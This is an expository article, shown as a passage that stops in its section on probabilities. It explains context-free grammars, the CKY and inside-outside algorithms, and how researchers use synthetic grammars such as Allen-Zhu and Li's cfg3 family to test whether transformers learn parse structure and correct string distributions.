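# How transformers learn synthetic context-free grammars and represent their parse trees

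## Context-free grammars, parsing and transformers

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that builds strings out of nested parts. Linguists use such grammars to describe sentences, and programmers use them to define computer languages. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, usually learns by predicting the next token in a string (a word, a piece of a word, or in this field often a single letter or digit). Its training data don't mark where the nested parts begin and end. Researchers train transformers on text from grammars they design themselves to test whether a transformer that predicts well also learns to represent this hidden structure. If it does, they want to know whether it uses anything like existing parsing algorithms.

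### Rules, trees and probabilities

Each rule of a context-free grammar rewrites one symbol as a sequence of symbols. The standard definition, given in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), has four parts: a set of terminals, a set of nonterminals, a set of rules, and a nonterminal to start from (usually called S, or the root in many papers on transformers). A terminal is a symbol that appears in the final string. A nonterminal is a hidden category, such as "noun phrase", that a rule must still rewrite. The grammar is called "context-free" because the left-hand side of every rule is a single nonterminal, so a rule for noun phrases applies to any noun phrase, whatever is next to it.

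Four of their rules for English are NP → Det Nominal, Nominal → Noun, Det → a, and Noun → flight. Starting from NP, these produce "a flight". The parse tree records which rules produced which parts of the string. Here it has an NP at the top, with a Det over "a" and a Nominal over "flight". A span is any stretch of adjacent tokens, and a constituent is a span that a single nonterminal produces in the parse tree. In "I prefer a morning flight", the words "a morning flight" form a constituent because one NP produces all of them, while "prefer a" is a span but not a constituent. Parsing recovers the tree from the string.

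A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, assigns a probability to each rule. The probabilities of all the rules for a given nonterminal add up to 1, and the grammar generates a string by independently drawing a rule for each nonterminal until none remain. The probability of a parse tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its parse trees. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, calculate these probabilities for the command "Book the dinner flight" under a small invented grammar. The tree for the sensible reading (book a flight that serves dinner) has probability 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the tree for the other reading (book a flight on behalf of the dinner) has probability 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. The string's probability is therefore about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the sensible tree accounts for 78% of it.

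### Two toy grammars and two sorts of ambiguity

Two very small grammars are enough to show most of what matters later.

```
Grammar A:   S → X c  (0.9)      Grammar B:   S → S S  (0.4)
             S → Y d  (0.1)                   S → a    (0.6)
             X → a b  (1)
             Y → a b  (1)
```

Grammar A generates only two strings, "a b c" with probability 0.9 and "a b d" with probability 0.1. Either X or Y could have produced "a b", and only the next token shows which. This is local ambiguity, in which a substring has several possible parses but the whole string has only one. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) gives an English example, a sentence that begins "the complex houses". A reader easily takes all three words for a noun phrase, although "houses" is the verb.

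Grammar B generates strings of a's of any length. It is recursive, meaning that S can contain another S. The strings "a" and "a a" have one parse tree each, but "a a a" has two, because the first S can split the string after its first token or after its second. Nothing in the string favours either tree, and no further token is coming to decide the matter. This is global ambiguity: the whole string has more than one parse tree. The English example in Jurafsky and Martin is Groucho Marx's line about shooting an elephant in his pajamas, where the pajamas may be on the hunter or on the elephant. (Parley and colleagues use "global ambiguity" more narrowly, for strings whose parses have different symbols at the root. By that usage "a a a" would not count.)

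Under Grammar B, the number of trees grows quickly with string length, from 5 for four tokens to 4,862 for ten and more than 1.7 billion for twenty. Tree entropy is a standard measure of how uncertain the tree remains once the string is known, and it is exactly one bit for "a a a".

Recursion can also produce derivations that never end. Nowak and Cotterell (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*, call a grammar tight if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, which leaves zero probability for infinite trees. Grammar B is tight because each S produces 0.8 new S's on average, so derivations end with probability 1. The average string is three tokens long. If the two probabilities were swapped, a third of all derivations would never end.

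### The chart and the CKY algorithm

Checking a billion trees one by one is impractical, but those trees share most of their parts. Dynamic programming uses this overlap by solving each subproblem once, storing the answer in a table, and building larger answers from the stored ones. In parsing, the table is called the chart and has one entry for each span and nonterminal. This works because the way a nonterminal can be rewritten in a context-free grammar never depends on its surroundings. A parser that has found a noun phrase between two points in the string can therefore reuse it in every larger analysis that needs it.

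The best-known algorithm of this kind is CKY, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It requires a grammar in Chomsky normal form, where each rule rewrites a nonterminal as either two nonterminals or one terminal. Grammar B already has this form. Grammar A needs a few helper symbols, as in the rules S → X C and C → c, but these change neither its strings nor their probabilities.

Number the gaps between tokens from 0, before the first token, to n, after the last, so that the span (i, k) runs from gap i to gap k. CKY begins with single tokens and enters every nonterminal that has a rule for that token. It then moves on to spans of two tokens, three tokens and so forth, with the same step each time:

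The nonterminal A goes into the entry for (i, k) if the grammar has a rule A → B C and there is a gap j between i and k such that B is in the entry for (i, j) and C is in the entry for (j, k).

If S ends up in the entry for (0, n), the string belongs to the language. To get the most probable parse as well, the algorithm stores a number in place of a yes or no:

best(A, i, k) = the largest value of P(A → B C) × best(B, i, j) × best(C, j, k), over all rules A → B C and all gaps j

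Each chart entry stores pointers to the two entries it came from, so the parser can recover the winning tree.

For "a b c" under Grammar A, the chart entry for the first two tokens contains both X and Y. Only X can combine with the c, so Y stays in the chart as a valid local parse that is not part of the finished tree. Any parser that works from short spans to long ones accumulates such unused parses, and more of them as local ambiguity increases.

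The main step runs once for every choice of three gaps i < j < k. A string of n tokens has (n³ − n)/6 such choices, which is 4 for three tokens and about 4.5 million for three hundred. Each choice requires a pass over the rules, so the running time grows with the cube of the string's length multiplied by the number of rules, which can be as large as N³ for a grammar with N nonterminals. Many synthetic grammars have rules with three symbols on the right-hand side, which would make the running time of a naive version grow with the fourth power of the length. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, note that splitting each such rule into two shorter ones restores cubic running time.

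### Inside and outside probabilities

CKY keeps only the best way of building each span. For the probability of a string all the ways have to count, so the maximum gives way to a sum. The inside probability of a nonterminal A over a span is the probability that A produces exactly the tokens in that span. For a single token it is the probability of the rule that rewrites A into that token. For anything longer:

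inside(A, i, k) = Σ P(A → B C) × inside(B, i, j) × inside(C, j, k)

where the sum runs over all rules A → B C and all gaps j between i and k. The entry for S over the whole string is the probability of the string.

Grammar B has a single nonterminal, so the whole calculation for "a a a" fits in a few lines. Each token has inside probability 0.6. A span of two tokens has one possible split, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The full string has two splits, one token and then two or two tokens and then one, and each contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.144 = 0.03456. These contributions are the probabilities of the two parse trees, and their sum, 0.06912, is the probability of the string. (The CKY version with the maximum would stop at 0.03456 and return one of the two trees, with no reason to prefer it.)

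Inside probabilities describe what happens within a span and are blind to everything around it. The outside probability fills that gap. It is the probability of everything around a span, given that the nonterminal is there. The computation runs in the other direction, from the whole string down to single tokens. It starts from outside(S, 0, n) = 1, with zero for every other nonterminal over the full string. After that there are two cases, because a nonterminal A can be the right-hand or the left-hand child of its parent B:

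outside(A, i, k) = Σ P(B → C A) × inside(C, h, i) × outside(B, h, k) + Σ P(B → A C) × inside(C, k, m) × outside(B, i, m)

In the first sum, the sibling C lies to the left and begins at some gap h before i. In the second, it lies to the right and ends at some gap m after k. Eisner (2016), in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, writes β for inside and α for outside, while Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, do the reverse.

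Multiply the inside and outside values of an entry and the result is the total probability of all parse trees that contain it. Divide by the probability of the string, and out comes the chance that this span really is a constituent of that type. For the first two tokens of "a a a", the parent must be the S over the whole string and the sibling must be the last token, so the outside probability is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24. Then 0.144 × 0.24 = 0.03456, and 0.03456 / 0.06912 = 0.5. Half the probability lies with trees that group the first two tokens together, as one would expect from two equally probable trees. The complete chart looks like this:

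| Span | Inside | Outside | Chance of being a constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| any single token | 0.6 | 0.1152 | 1 |
| tokens 1–2 | 0.144 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| tokens 2–3 | 0.144 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| tokens 1–3 | 0.06912 | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues leave out the final division, so what they call the marginal probability of tokens 1–2 would be 0.03456.

The same arithmetic distinguishes X from Y in Grammar A. In "a b c", both have inside probability 1 over the first two tokens, so those tokens alone can't separate them. X has outside probability 0.9, while Y has outside probability 0 because it must be followed by a d. After division by the sentence's probability, X has probability 1 and Y has probability 0.

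Eisner's paper explains that the outside probability of an entry is the derivative of the string's probability with respect to that entry's inside probability. For example, if the inside probability of 0.144 for tokens 1–2 increases slightly, the string's probability of 0.06912 increases by 0.24 times as much. Backpropagation, which computes the derivatives used to train neural networks, therefore turns any inside algorithm into an inside-outside algorithm, increasing the computation by only a constant factor. This is not evidence that a trained network runs either algorithm when it processes a string.

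### Predicting the next token takes something more

Computing outside probabilities requires the whole string, but a model that predicts the next token has only the part to the left. Inside probabilities over that part are not enough either. After "a b" in Grammar A, they are 1 for both X and Y, yet the correct prediction is c with probability 0.9 and d with probability 0.1. The prediction also depends on how likely the start symbol is to produce X or Y.

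Allen-Zhu and Li describe the extra step as a second dynamic program. Their first program records whether symbol a can produce the tokens between i and j, which is the ordinary chart. The second records whether symbol a can follow the first j tokens. It can if some symbol b can follow the first i tokens, the grammar has a rule b → c a, and c can produce the tokens from i to j. In Grammar A, S can stand at the beginning, S → X c is a rule, and X can produce "a b", so c can come next. By the same reasoning with Y, so can d. To match the grammar's distribution, a model needs the numerical version, which gives the probability that a symbol can follow a prefix.

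There is an exact way to obtain those numbers, which Jelinek and Lafferty published in 1991. It goes through the prefix probability, the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. The probability of a next token is then a ratio: the prefix probability with the token added, divided by the prefix probability without it. The probability that the string ends is the probability of the prefix as a complete string, divided by its prefix probability. In the form that Nowak and Cotterell give, the recurrence is

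prefix(A, i, k) = Σ L(B C | A) × inside(B, i, j) × prefix(C, j, k)

with a sum over B, C and the gap j. B lies entirely within the prefix. C begins within it and may run on past its end. The factor L(B C | A) is the expected number of times that B and C appear as siblings along the left edge of a tree that grows from A. The grammar alone determines it, so a parser can work it out once, in advance.

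For Grammar B, L is 0.4 / (1 − 0.4) = 2/3. Every string begins with an a, so the prefix "a" has probability 1. The prefix "a a" has probability 2/3 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.4, and "a a a" has probability 2/3 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.144 × 1) = 0.256. The probability that another a follows is therefore 0.4 after one token, 0.256 / 0.4 = 0.64 after two, and 0.73 after three. A model that used only the last token could do no better than predict a probability of 2/3 every time.

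Pasti, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing*, show that parsing prefixes doesn't require a special algorithm. They rewrite a grammar into a slightly larger one that generates exactly the prefixes of the original strings, then use an ordinary parser with the new grammar. In their test on a grammar of 35,016 rules, parsing prefixes took about 2.9 times as long as parsing complete strings, and computing the probabilities of all possible next tokens took only about 1.2 times as long as parsing prefixes. The time grew with string length in much the same way in all three cases.

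Exact next-token prediction and parsing are therefore closely related computations, but a model can predict well without parsing. Under Grammar B, the correct prediction depends only on how many a's have appeared, so a counter with a short lookup table would reproduce the numbers above without representing any constituents. We often can't tell from predictions alone whether a trained transformer uses a chart or a counter, without also examining the network's internals.

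### What a transformer computes

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a token position at a given layer is called that position's hidden state. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the keys at all the positions i has access to, and converts the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the hidden state at i. A layer does this several times in parallel, with separate "heads" that each have their own queries, keys and values. Because the comparison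 alone ignores word order, the model also needs some signal of position, either a vector for each absolute position or a term that depends on the distance between two tokens.

Attention attracts much interest in this field because it is the only way a transformer can move information from one position to another. The central step of CKY joins a span that ends at gap j to a span that begins there. If a transformer does anything similar, some attention head has to bring together the information about the two spans.

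The models are small by current standards. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, hidden states of 768 numbers and about 86 million parameters. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports experiments with smaller versions of the same design and a window of 256 tokens. The depth of these networks appears not to match the textbook algorithm. CKY goes through one round for each span width, so a string of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, while the networks have at most 12 layers, however long the string is.

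Causal language modeling, one of two training methods used throughout the literature, trains a model to predict each token from those before it. In a causal model such as GPT-2, attention reaches only the current and earlier positions. Training lowers the average negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next token. This average is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so on text from a PCFG the ideal causal model outputs exactly the ratios of prefix probabilities described above.

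A masked language model predicts hidden tokens from the context on both sides. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the original example. In the usual recipe, which Allen-Zhu and Li followed for their masked model, the training program picks 15% of the tokens for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the masked model also sees the context to the right, which a causal model lacks, the inside and outside probabilities are enough to predict a single hidden token. For each nonterminal that could stand at that position, the calculation multiplies the outside probability by the probability of the rule that yields a given token. It then adds these products for each candidate token and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Causal and masked training therefore set different problems even when the grammar is the same,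 and a finding about one kind of model need not hold for the other.

The training data contains no trees in either case. Researchers look for information about nonterminals in the hidden states using probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from hidden states. If the information is there, the network must have extracted it from the strings.

### Why researchers invent the grammar

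Researchers train transformers on synthetic text, even though there is so much real text, partly because nobody has the true grammar of English. The reference trees for English sentences come from treebanks, which linguists usually make by running a parser over each sentence and correcting its output by hand, and those trees reflect the annotators' conventions. The problem is worse for probabilities, because English text has no exact PCFG probabilities to check a model's answers against. For example, a plain PCFG with one category for noun phrases has a single probability for turning a noun phrase into a pronoun. In a corpus of telephone conversations that Jurafsky and Martin cite, 91% of subjects were pronouns, compared with 34% of objects, so the PCFG gets both figures wrong.

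A network may also use meaning rather than grammar to find the subject of a sentence, for example by relying on the fact that dogs bite and bones do not. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell, in which probes recovered markedly worse parse trees from language models when the sentences were grammatical but meaningless. Text from an artificial PCFG has no meaning for a network to use. As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues used a PCFG fitted to English trees, which generates meaningless text with English-like structure.

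Allen-Zhu and Li give a more methodological reason. Showing that a network carries out an algorithm requires a known algorithm for the task, and there was none for most of what language models do well. Context-free parsing has a textbook algorithm but is hard enough that shallow tricks can fail. An artificial grammar can also generate as much data as needed. They trained each model on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings, so there was almost no chance that a test string had appeared in training. And because the designer sets every rule, theory can sometimes predict how much data learning should take. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) lists a series of such predictions for one family of random grammars with a fixed tree shape.

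With an artificial grammar, researchers know the correct answers and can check a transformer against them. After "a a", for example, a model trained on Grammar B should assign probability 0.64 to another a. A representation that grouped the first two tokens of "a a a" with certainty would be wrong, because the correct probability of that grouping is one half. Artificial grammars are far from real language, though, so researchers have to check separately how much carries over from strings of a's and b's to English.

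## What makes a synthetic grammar hard

Researchers can make a synthetic grammar harder in at least four ways. The strings can be long, so that a model has to connect tokens hundreds of positions apart. The grammar can be locally ambiguous, like Grammar A, or globally ambiguous, like Grammar B. It can also be recursive, which removes any limit on how deeply constituents nest.

Ambiguity, recursion and string length can vary independently. Grammar A is ambiguous but trivial, because it has only two strings. Nested brackets are recursive and can be arbitrarily long, but it is always clear which bracket closes which. Papers have also chosen different combinations of these properties. The grammars in *Unraveling Syntax* are recursive and unambiguous, while *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (2023) uses randomly generated PCFGs and reports that transformers parse them worse as tree entropy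 rises. Allen-Zhu and Li used grammars with long strings, a great deal of local ambiguity, almost no global ambiguity and no recursion.

### The cfg3 grammars

The five main grammars, from easiest to hardest, are cfg3b, cfg3i, cfg3h, cfg3g and cfg3f. Each is layered, meaning that its symbols are divided into levels and every rule rewrites a symbol into symbols from the next level. The seven levels are the root, five levels of three nonterminals each, and a bottom level of three terminals (1, 2 and 3). Every rule produces two or three symbols, and all the rules for a given nonterminal are equally probable. Getting from the root to the terminals takes six steps, so a string can have from 2⁶ = 64 to 3⁶ = 729 tokens.

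The nonterminals have numbers for names. These are the rules for two of the lowest ones in cfg3f:

```
8 → 1 2          9 → 1 1
8 → 3 1 1        9 → 3 3
8 → 3 3 1        9 → 1 2 1
```

Within a longer string, the tokens 1 2 1 1 1 1 could be an 8 followed by two 9s (1 2, then 1 1, then 1 1), or two 9s (1 2 1, then 1 1) with the last 1 belonging to the next constituent. A few more 1s wouldn't settle it, because both readings can continue in pairs, so a parser has to see what follows the run of 1s. No two of these rules share a right-hand side. The ambiguity arises because some rules produce two symbols and others three, which lets the boundaries between constituents shift. The random grammars of Parley and colleagues get their local ambiguity in the same way. In cfg3f the problem repeats one level up, where a parser must group uncertain 8s and 9s into larger constituents.

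Once the whole string is available, the nonterminals above each token can nearly always be determined uniquely. Allen-Zhu and Li say this holds "with a high probability", which is weaker than a guarantee but enough for most of their experiments.

The five grammars differ mainly in how many rules each nonterminal has:

| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median string length | 95th percentile of length |
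|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2, and neighboring symbols in a rule always differ | 278 | 342 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 | 386 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 | 300 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 | 341 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 | 364 |

Length doesn't explain the order of difficulty, since cfg3i has the longest strings and is the second easiest. KL divergence measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match. For a model with the original GPT-2 design, it was 0.00008 on cfg3b and 0.00455 on cfg3f, more than fifty times as much, even though a typical cfg3f string is shorter. The authors say cfg3f is right at the limit of what a network the size of GPT-2 small can learn.

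String length can still be increased separately. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) adds an eighth level to cfg3f to make a grammar called cfg3k. This doubles the length of the strings, so a cubic-time parser has to do eight times as much work. Another grammar, cfg3j, also has the extra level but fewer rules, and its difficulty is between that of cfg3f and cfg3k.

### Counting the derivations

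Even with only three symbols per level, a grammar can have an enormous number of derivations. The grammar cfg3b, for example, has two rules per nonterminal. If every rule had two symbols on the right, the tree would contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 nonterminals, which would allow 2⁶³ derivations, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. If every rule had three symbols on the right, there would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nonterminals and 2³⁶⁴ derivations, or about 4 × 10¹⁰⁹. The actual grammars mix the two kinds of rule, so their totals fall between these numbers.

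Two derivations can produce the same string, so these figures don't count strings directly. Entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a string, better measures how varied the strings are. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated it at about 169 bits for cfg3b and 268 bits for cfg3f, using 20,000 samples per grammar. An entropy of 268 bits corresponds to an even choice among roughly 5 × 10⁸⁰ strings. No model can memorize that many, and guessing won't work either, because almost none of the more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible 300-token strings over a three-symbol alphabet are grammatical.

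### Why fewer symbols make parsing harder

A grammar with fewer symbols tends to be harder to parse, even though there is less to learn. Three symbols can form only 9 pairs and 27 triples. In cfg3f, four of the nine possible pairs of terminals are the right-hand side of some rule, so two neighboring tokens will very often match a rule whether or not they form a constituent.

A level with 81 symbols, by contrast, can form 6,561 pairs and more than half a million triples. If each of the 27 nonterminals above it had four rules, only 108 of those pairs and triples would match a rule. A pair would rarely match one by accident, so a greedy parser, which groups symbols as soon as they match a rule, would seldom have to undo a grouping.

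Allen-Zhu and Li built two grammars along these lines. From the root down, cfg3e1 has 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 27 and 9 symbols per level, and cfg3e2 has 1, 3, 9, 27, 27, 9 and 4. The entropy of cfg3e2 is 256 bits, nearly the same as that of cfg3f. But the original GPT-2 design reached a KL divergence of 0.00031 on cfg3e2, about a fifteenth of the figure for cfg3f, and 0.00019 on cfg3e1. So the variety of the strings isn't what makes cfg3f hard. cfg3e2 also has only four terminals, one more than cfg3f, which suggests that having many symbols in the middle levels can make up for having few at the bottom.

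(The paper contradicts itself here. Its main text and one appendix say that more symbols usually make a grammar easier, while a figure caption and another appendix say the reverse. The measurements support the main text.)

### An English grammar for comparison

The grammar of real English is easy by this standard. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a context-free grammar from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with parse trees. They dropped every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times, mainly to save computing time when checking the models' output, which left 156 rules and 44 symbols. The 30 terminals are parts of speech, such as "plural noun", rather than words.

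A two-layer transformer with 135,000 parameters learned this grammar well enough that about 95% of the strings it generated were grammatical. A model with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Small models like these failed on cfg3f, which required a model close to the size of GPT-2 small (86 million parameters).

The paper's explanation is that English has little local ambiguity. If an adverb comes right before an adjective, as in "very happy", the two must belong to an adjective phrase regardless of context. This is plausible, but the two grammars also differ in other ways. The English strings average only 28 tokens, and a string counts as correct only if all of it is grammatical. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate per token, one that got 95% of 28-token strings right would get only about 63% of 250-token strings right. Some of the gap between the two grammars must therefore be due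 to length alone. The contrast between cfg3f and cfg3e2, whose trees have the same number of levels, is better evidence about ambiguity.

The English grammar is also recursive, because a sentence can contain another sentence. Its longest rule rewrites a sentence as an opening quotation mark, another sentence, a comma, a closing quotation mark, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop, as in "'We won,' the coach said." A tiny model can still learn this grammar, so recursion doesn't make a grammar hard if the strings are short and the nesting is usually shallow.

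Would actual words make the task harder? Allen-Zhu and Li think not, on the grounds that a transformer can simply store each word's part of speech in the vector it assigns to that word. They tested the idea on cfg3i by replacing each terminal with a token drawn at random from a set of tokens. When the three sets didn't overlap, the original GPT-2 design generated grammatical strings at least 98% of the time. When the sets overlapped and there were 90 tokens in all, its accuracy dropped to between 70% and 75%, while a version that uses relative positions in its attention stayed above 90%. A token that can stand for two terminals, much as "book" can be a noun or a verb, is one more source of local ambiguity, and in this case it did hurt. (With 300 overlapping tokens, accuracy was back at 100%, so overlap alone can't be the whole explanation.)

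### Unbalanced trees

Every token in a cfg3 string sits below exactly six nonterminals, whereas natural parse trees are much less regular. To check that their results didn't depend on this regularity, Allen-Zhu and Li made three more families of five grammars each, cfg8, cfg9 and cfg0, and allowed rules with a single symbol on the right. Such a rule passes a symbol down a level without splitting it, so merging the two nodes it connects makes some branches of the tree shorter than others.

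The cfg8 family has seven levels and rules of one, two or three symbols, and otherwise follows the recipe for cfg3. The cfg0 family has eleven levels and rules of one or two symbols. Both families are globally ambiguous. Single-symbol rules can cause this. For example, suppose S can become X or X Y, X can become "a b" or "a", and Y can become "b". Then "a b" has two parse trees, one with a single X over both tokens and one with X over "a" and Y over "b".

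There is also less room for a string to identify its tree uniquely. In cfg8d each nonterminal has three rules. If those rules average two symbols, a typical tree has about 63 nonterminals and 64 tokens, or roughly one three-way choice per token. With three terminals, a token can't carry more information than one three-way choice, so giving each tree its own string would use nearly all the possible strings. Allen-Zhu and Li gave cfg8d and cfg8e a fourth terminal for a related reason. They found that with three, a random string was only a few edits away from a grammatical one.

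Global ambiguity matters here because the next experiment trains probes to recover the nonterminals above each token from the hidden states. If a string has several parse trees, most tokens have several correct answers, and a low probe score can't be used to judge the model. The cfg9 family therefore has unbalanced trees but mostly unique parses. It has four symbols in every level below the root, and only one nonterminal per level may have a single-symbol rule. Each candidate grammar was also tested on a few strings generated from it, and discarded if a dynamic program found more than one parse. Only this family was suitable for probing. GPT-2 small learned to generate strings from all three families almost perfectly, especially the versions with relative or rotary positions (two ways of making attention depend on the distance between tokens).

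### A finite language

The main reservation about these grammars is still that they are not recursive in the strict sense. In a layered grammar, a symbol can produce only symbols from lower levels, so no symbol can contain itself. *IDL-Expressions* (2011) calls such a grammar non-recursive and points out that it can generate only finitely many strings. No cfg3 string is longer than 729 tokens, and adding a level, as in cfg3k, raises the maximum to 2,187. Allen-Zhu and Li describe their languages as "recursive", but the word fits only in the loose sense that rewriting happens repeatedly.

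Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, study the same kind of grammar and acknowledge that a large enough transformer could memorize a finite language. They add that the number of neurons this takes grows exponentially, which rules it out in practice for anything like cfg3f. A 12-layer network could, for example, handle cfg3f without memorizing it by devoting two layers to each of the six rewriting steps, but this method would fail on a grammar whose constituents nest without limit. Success on a layered grammar therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a procedure that would work at greater nesting depths.

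Nandakumar and colleagues defend the restriction as realistic, because human memory is limited and people rarely nest clauses deeply. I think this only partly justifies layered grammars. Nesting in English may be bounded, but a noun phrase inside another noun phrase follows the same rules as the outer one. In a layered grammar, each level has its own symbols and rules, so a model never has to apply what it learned at one level to another.

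 Bounded depth and layered symbols are separate assumptions, and human memory limits support only the first.

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted a grammar with dependencies that span hundreds of tokens and enough local ambiguity to make a greedy parser fail, which ruled out both brackets and the English grammar. They also wanted each string to have one clear tree with neatly separated levels, so that they could compare the tree with a model's hidden states. They made the rule probabilities equal because rare rules take longer to learn and make a network's workings harder to interpret, and they avoided larger grammars because those would have needed larger networks and longer training. The paper acknowledges that these choices limit its results: "We do not claim our results encompass all CFGs."

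## Measuring whether a model has learned a grammar's distribution

Saying that a transformer has learned a grammar such as cfg3f can mean that it generates only grammatical strings, that its strings cover the language broadly, or that it gives every string the same probability as the grammar does. The third condition implies the first two, but a model can meet the first two and still have the wrong probabilities.

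The table shows the difference by comparing five hypothetical models of Grammar A, a simple grammar that generates "a b c" 90% of the time and "a b d" the other 10%. KL divergence here is the average of log₂(true probability / model's probability) over strings drawn from the grammar.

| P("a b c") | P("a b d") | P("a b a"), ungrammatical | Valid strings | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits per string) |
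|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 0.47 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | infinite |
| 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.15 |

The model that splits probability evenly produces the entire language and never makes a grammatical mistake, but its KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per string. The model that gets one string in ten wrong has a lower divergence, 0.15 bits, because it keeps the nine-to-one ratio. So accuracy and KL divergence can rank two models in opposite orders.

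### Accuracy

Allen-Zhu and Li put start and end markers around each generated string, joined the strings into one long stream and cut it into windows of 512 tokens. They trained each model for 100,000 steps on 96 windows at a time, for a total of the 4.9 billion fresh tokens mentioned earlier. A fixed training set of 100 million tokens led to similar conclusions. They trained each model once per grammar and gave no confidence intervals, preferring to spend the computing time on more grammars and settings. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance.

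The first measure is completion accuracy. The model received the first c tokens of a fresh string from the grammar and generated the rest. A dynamic-programming parser then checked whether the whole string was grammatical.

The accuracy tests used prefixes of c = 0 and c = 50 tokens. With no prefix, a model that had memorized a single valid string would score 100%. It would fail with a 50-token prefix, about a fifth of a typical cfg3f string, because a fresh prefix of that length has almost certainly never appeared in training. Even with the longer prefix, accuracy doesn't measure whether the model has learned the right probabilities. In Grammar A, a model that follows "a b" with any mixture of the tokens c and d is 100% accurate.

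The result also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor more probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one. With no prefix, it then generates the same string every time, so its accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, as *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* points out.

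The models got most completions right in tests of more than 20,000 generated strings per case. The exception was the original GPT-2 design, which uses absolute positional embeddings and did not learn cfg3g or cfg3f well.

### Diversity

One way to measure the variety of a model's output is to estimate its entropy by sampling strings from the model and averaging −log₂ of the probability it assigns to each one. This estimate can be compared with the grammar's entropy, which is 268 bits for cfg3f. The estimate was 275 bits for the original GPT-2 design, 272 for the version with rotary positions, and 270 for the version with relative attention, so none of the models was producing only a small set of strings.

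However, matching entropy is weak evidence that a model has matched the distribution. The third model in the table above has exactly the right entropy but swaps the two probabilities. Mistakes also raise entropy by spreading probability over strings outside the language, which may be why the weakest model has the highest entropy. Entropy is a poor guide to quality even among the better models. Two simplified models with fixed attention patterns both had an entropy of 269 bits, which is closer to the true value than the relative-attention model's entropy, but their KL divergence was at least twice as large.

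The entropy estimate includes ungrammatical strings, but Allen-Zhu and Li's other test of variety uses only grammatical ones. It relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people there is about an even chance that two share a birthday. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) introduced the idea as a way to test image generators. If a generator can produce N equally probable images, a sample of about √N is quite likely to contain a duplicate. A sample of s images without a duplicate therefore suggests that N is at least roughly s².

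Allen-Zhu and Li applied this to parse trees as well as strings. A model's strings could all look different even if it reused one high-level plan and varied only the last rewriting step. To rule this out, they parsed 20,000 valid strings from each model and looked for repeats at every level of the tree. For cfg3f they found no repeats among the sequences of level-5 symbols below the root, or among the level-6 sequences below each level-2 symbol. From this they conclude that there are at least 20,000² = 4 × 10⁸ such sequences. The pattern of repeats across levels also matched that of strings from the grammar itself.

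The figure of 4 × 10⁸ is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. A sample of 20,000 contains about 2 × 10⁸ pairs, so if there were 4 × 10⁸ equally probable sequences, the expected number of repeats would be one half, and a sample would have no repeats 61% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a sample with no repeats rules out only totals below about 67 million. Both numbers are far smaller than the roughly 5 × 10⁸⁰ strings that correspond to an entropy of 268 bits. The birthday method would need a sample of more than 10⁴⁰ strings to reach that size.

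Uneven probabilities make the bound even looser. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise picks from a huge number of others. Twenty samples would probably contain a duplicate. Grammar B is more extreme, because its language is infinite but it generates "a" 60% of the time, so two samples are identical more than a third of the time. Uneven probabilities only add repeats, so a sample without repeats is still good evidence of variety.

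### Probabilities

Allen-Zhu and Li compared probabilities in two ways. The simpler is to compute how often each symbol occurs at each position (for a nonterminal, how often the token at that position lies below it in the parse tree). These frequencies closely matched between the models' strings and the grammar's, though the original GPT-2 design showed visible differences on cfg3g and cfg3f.

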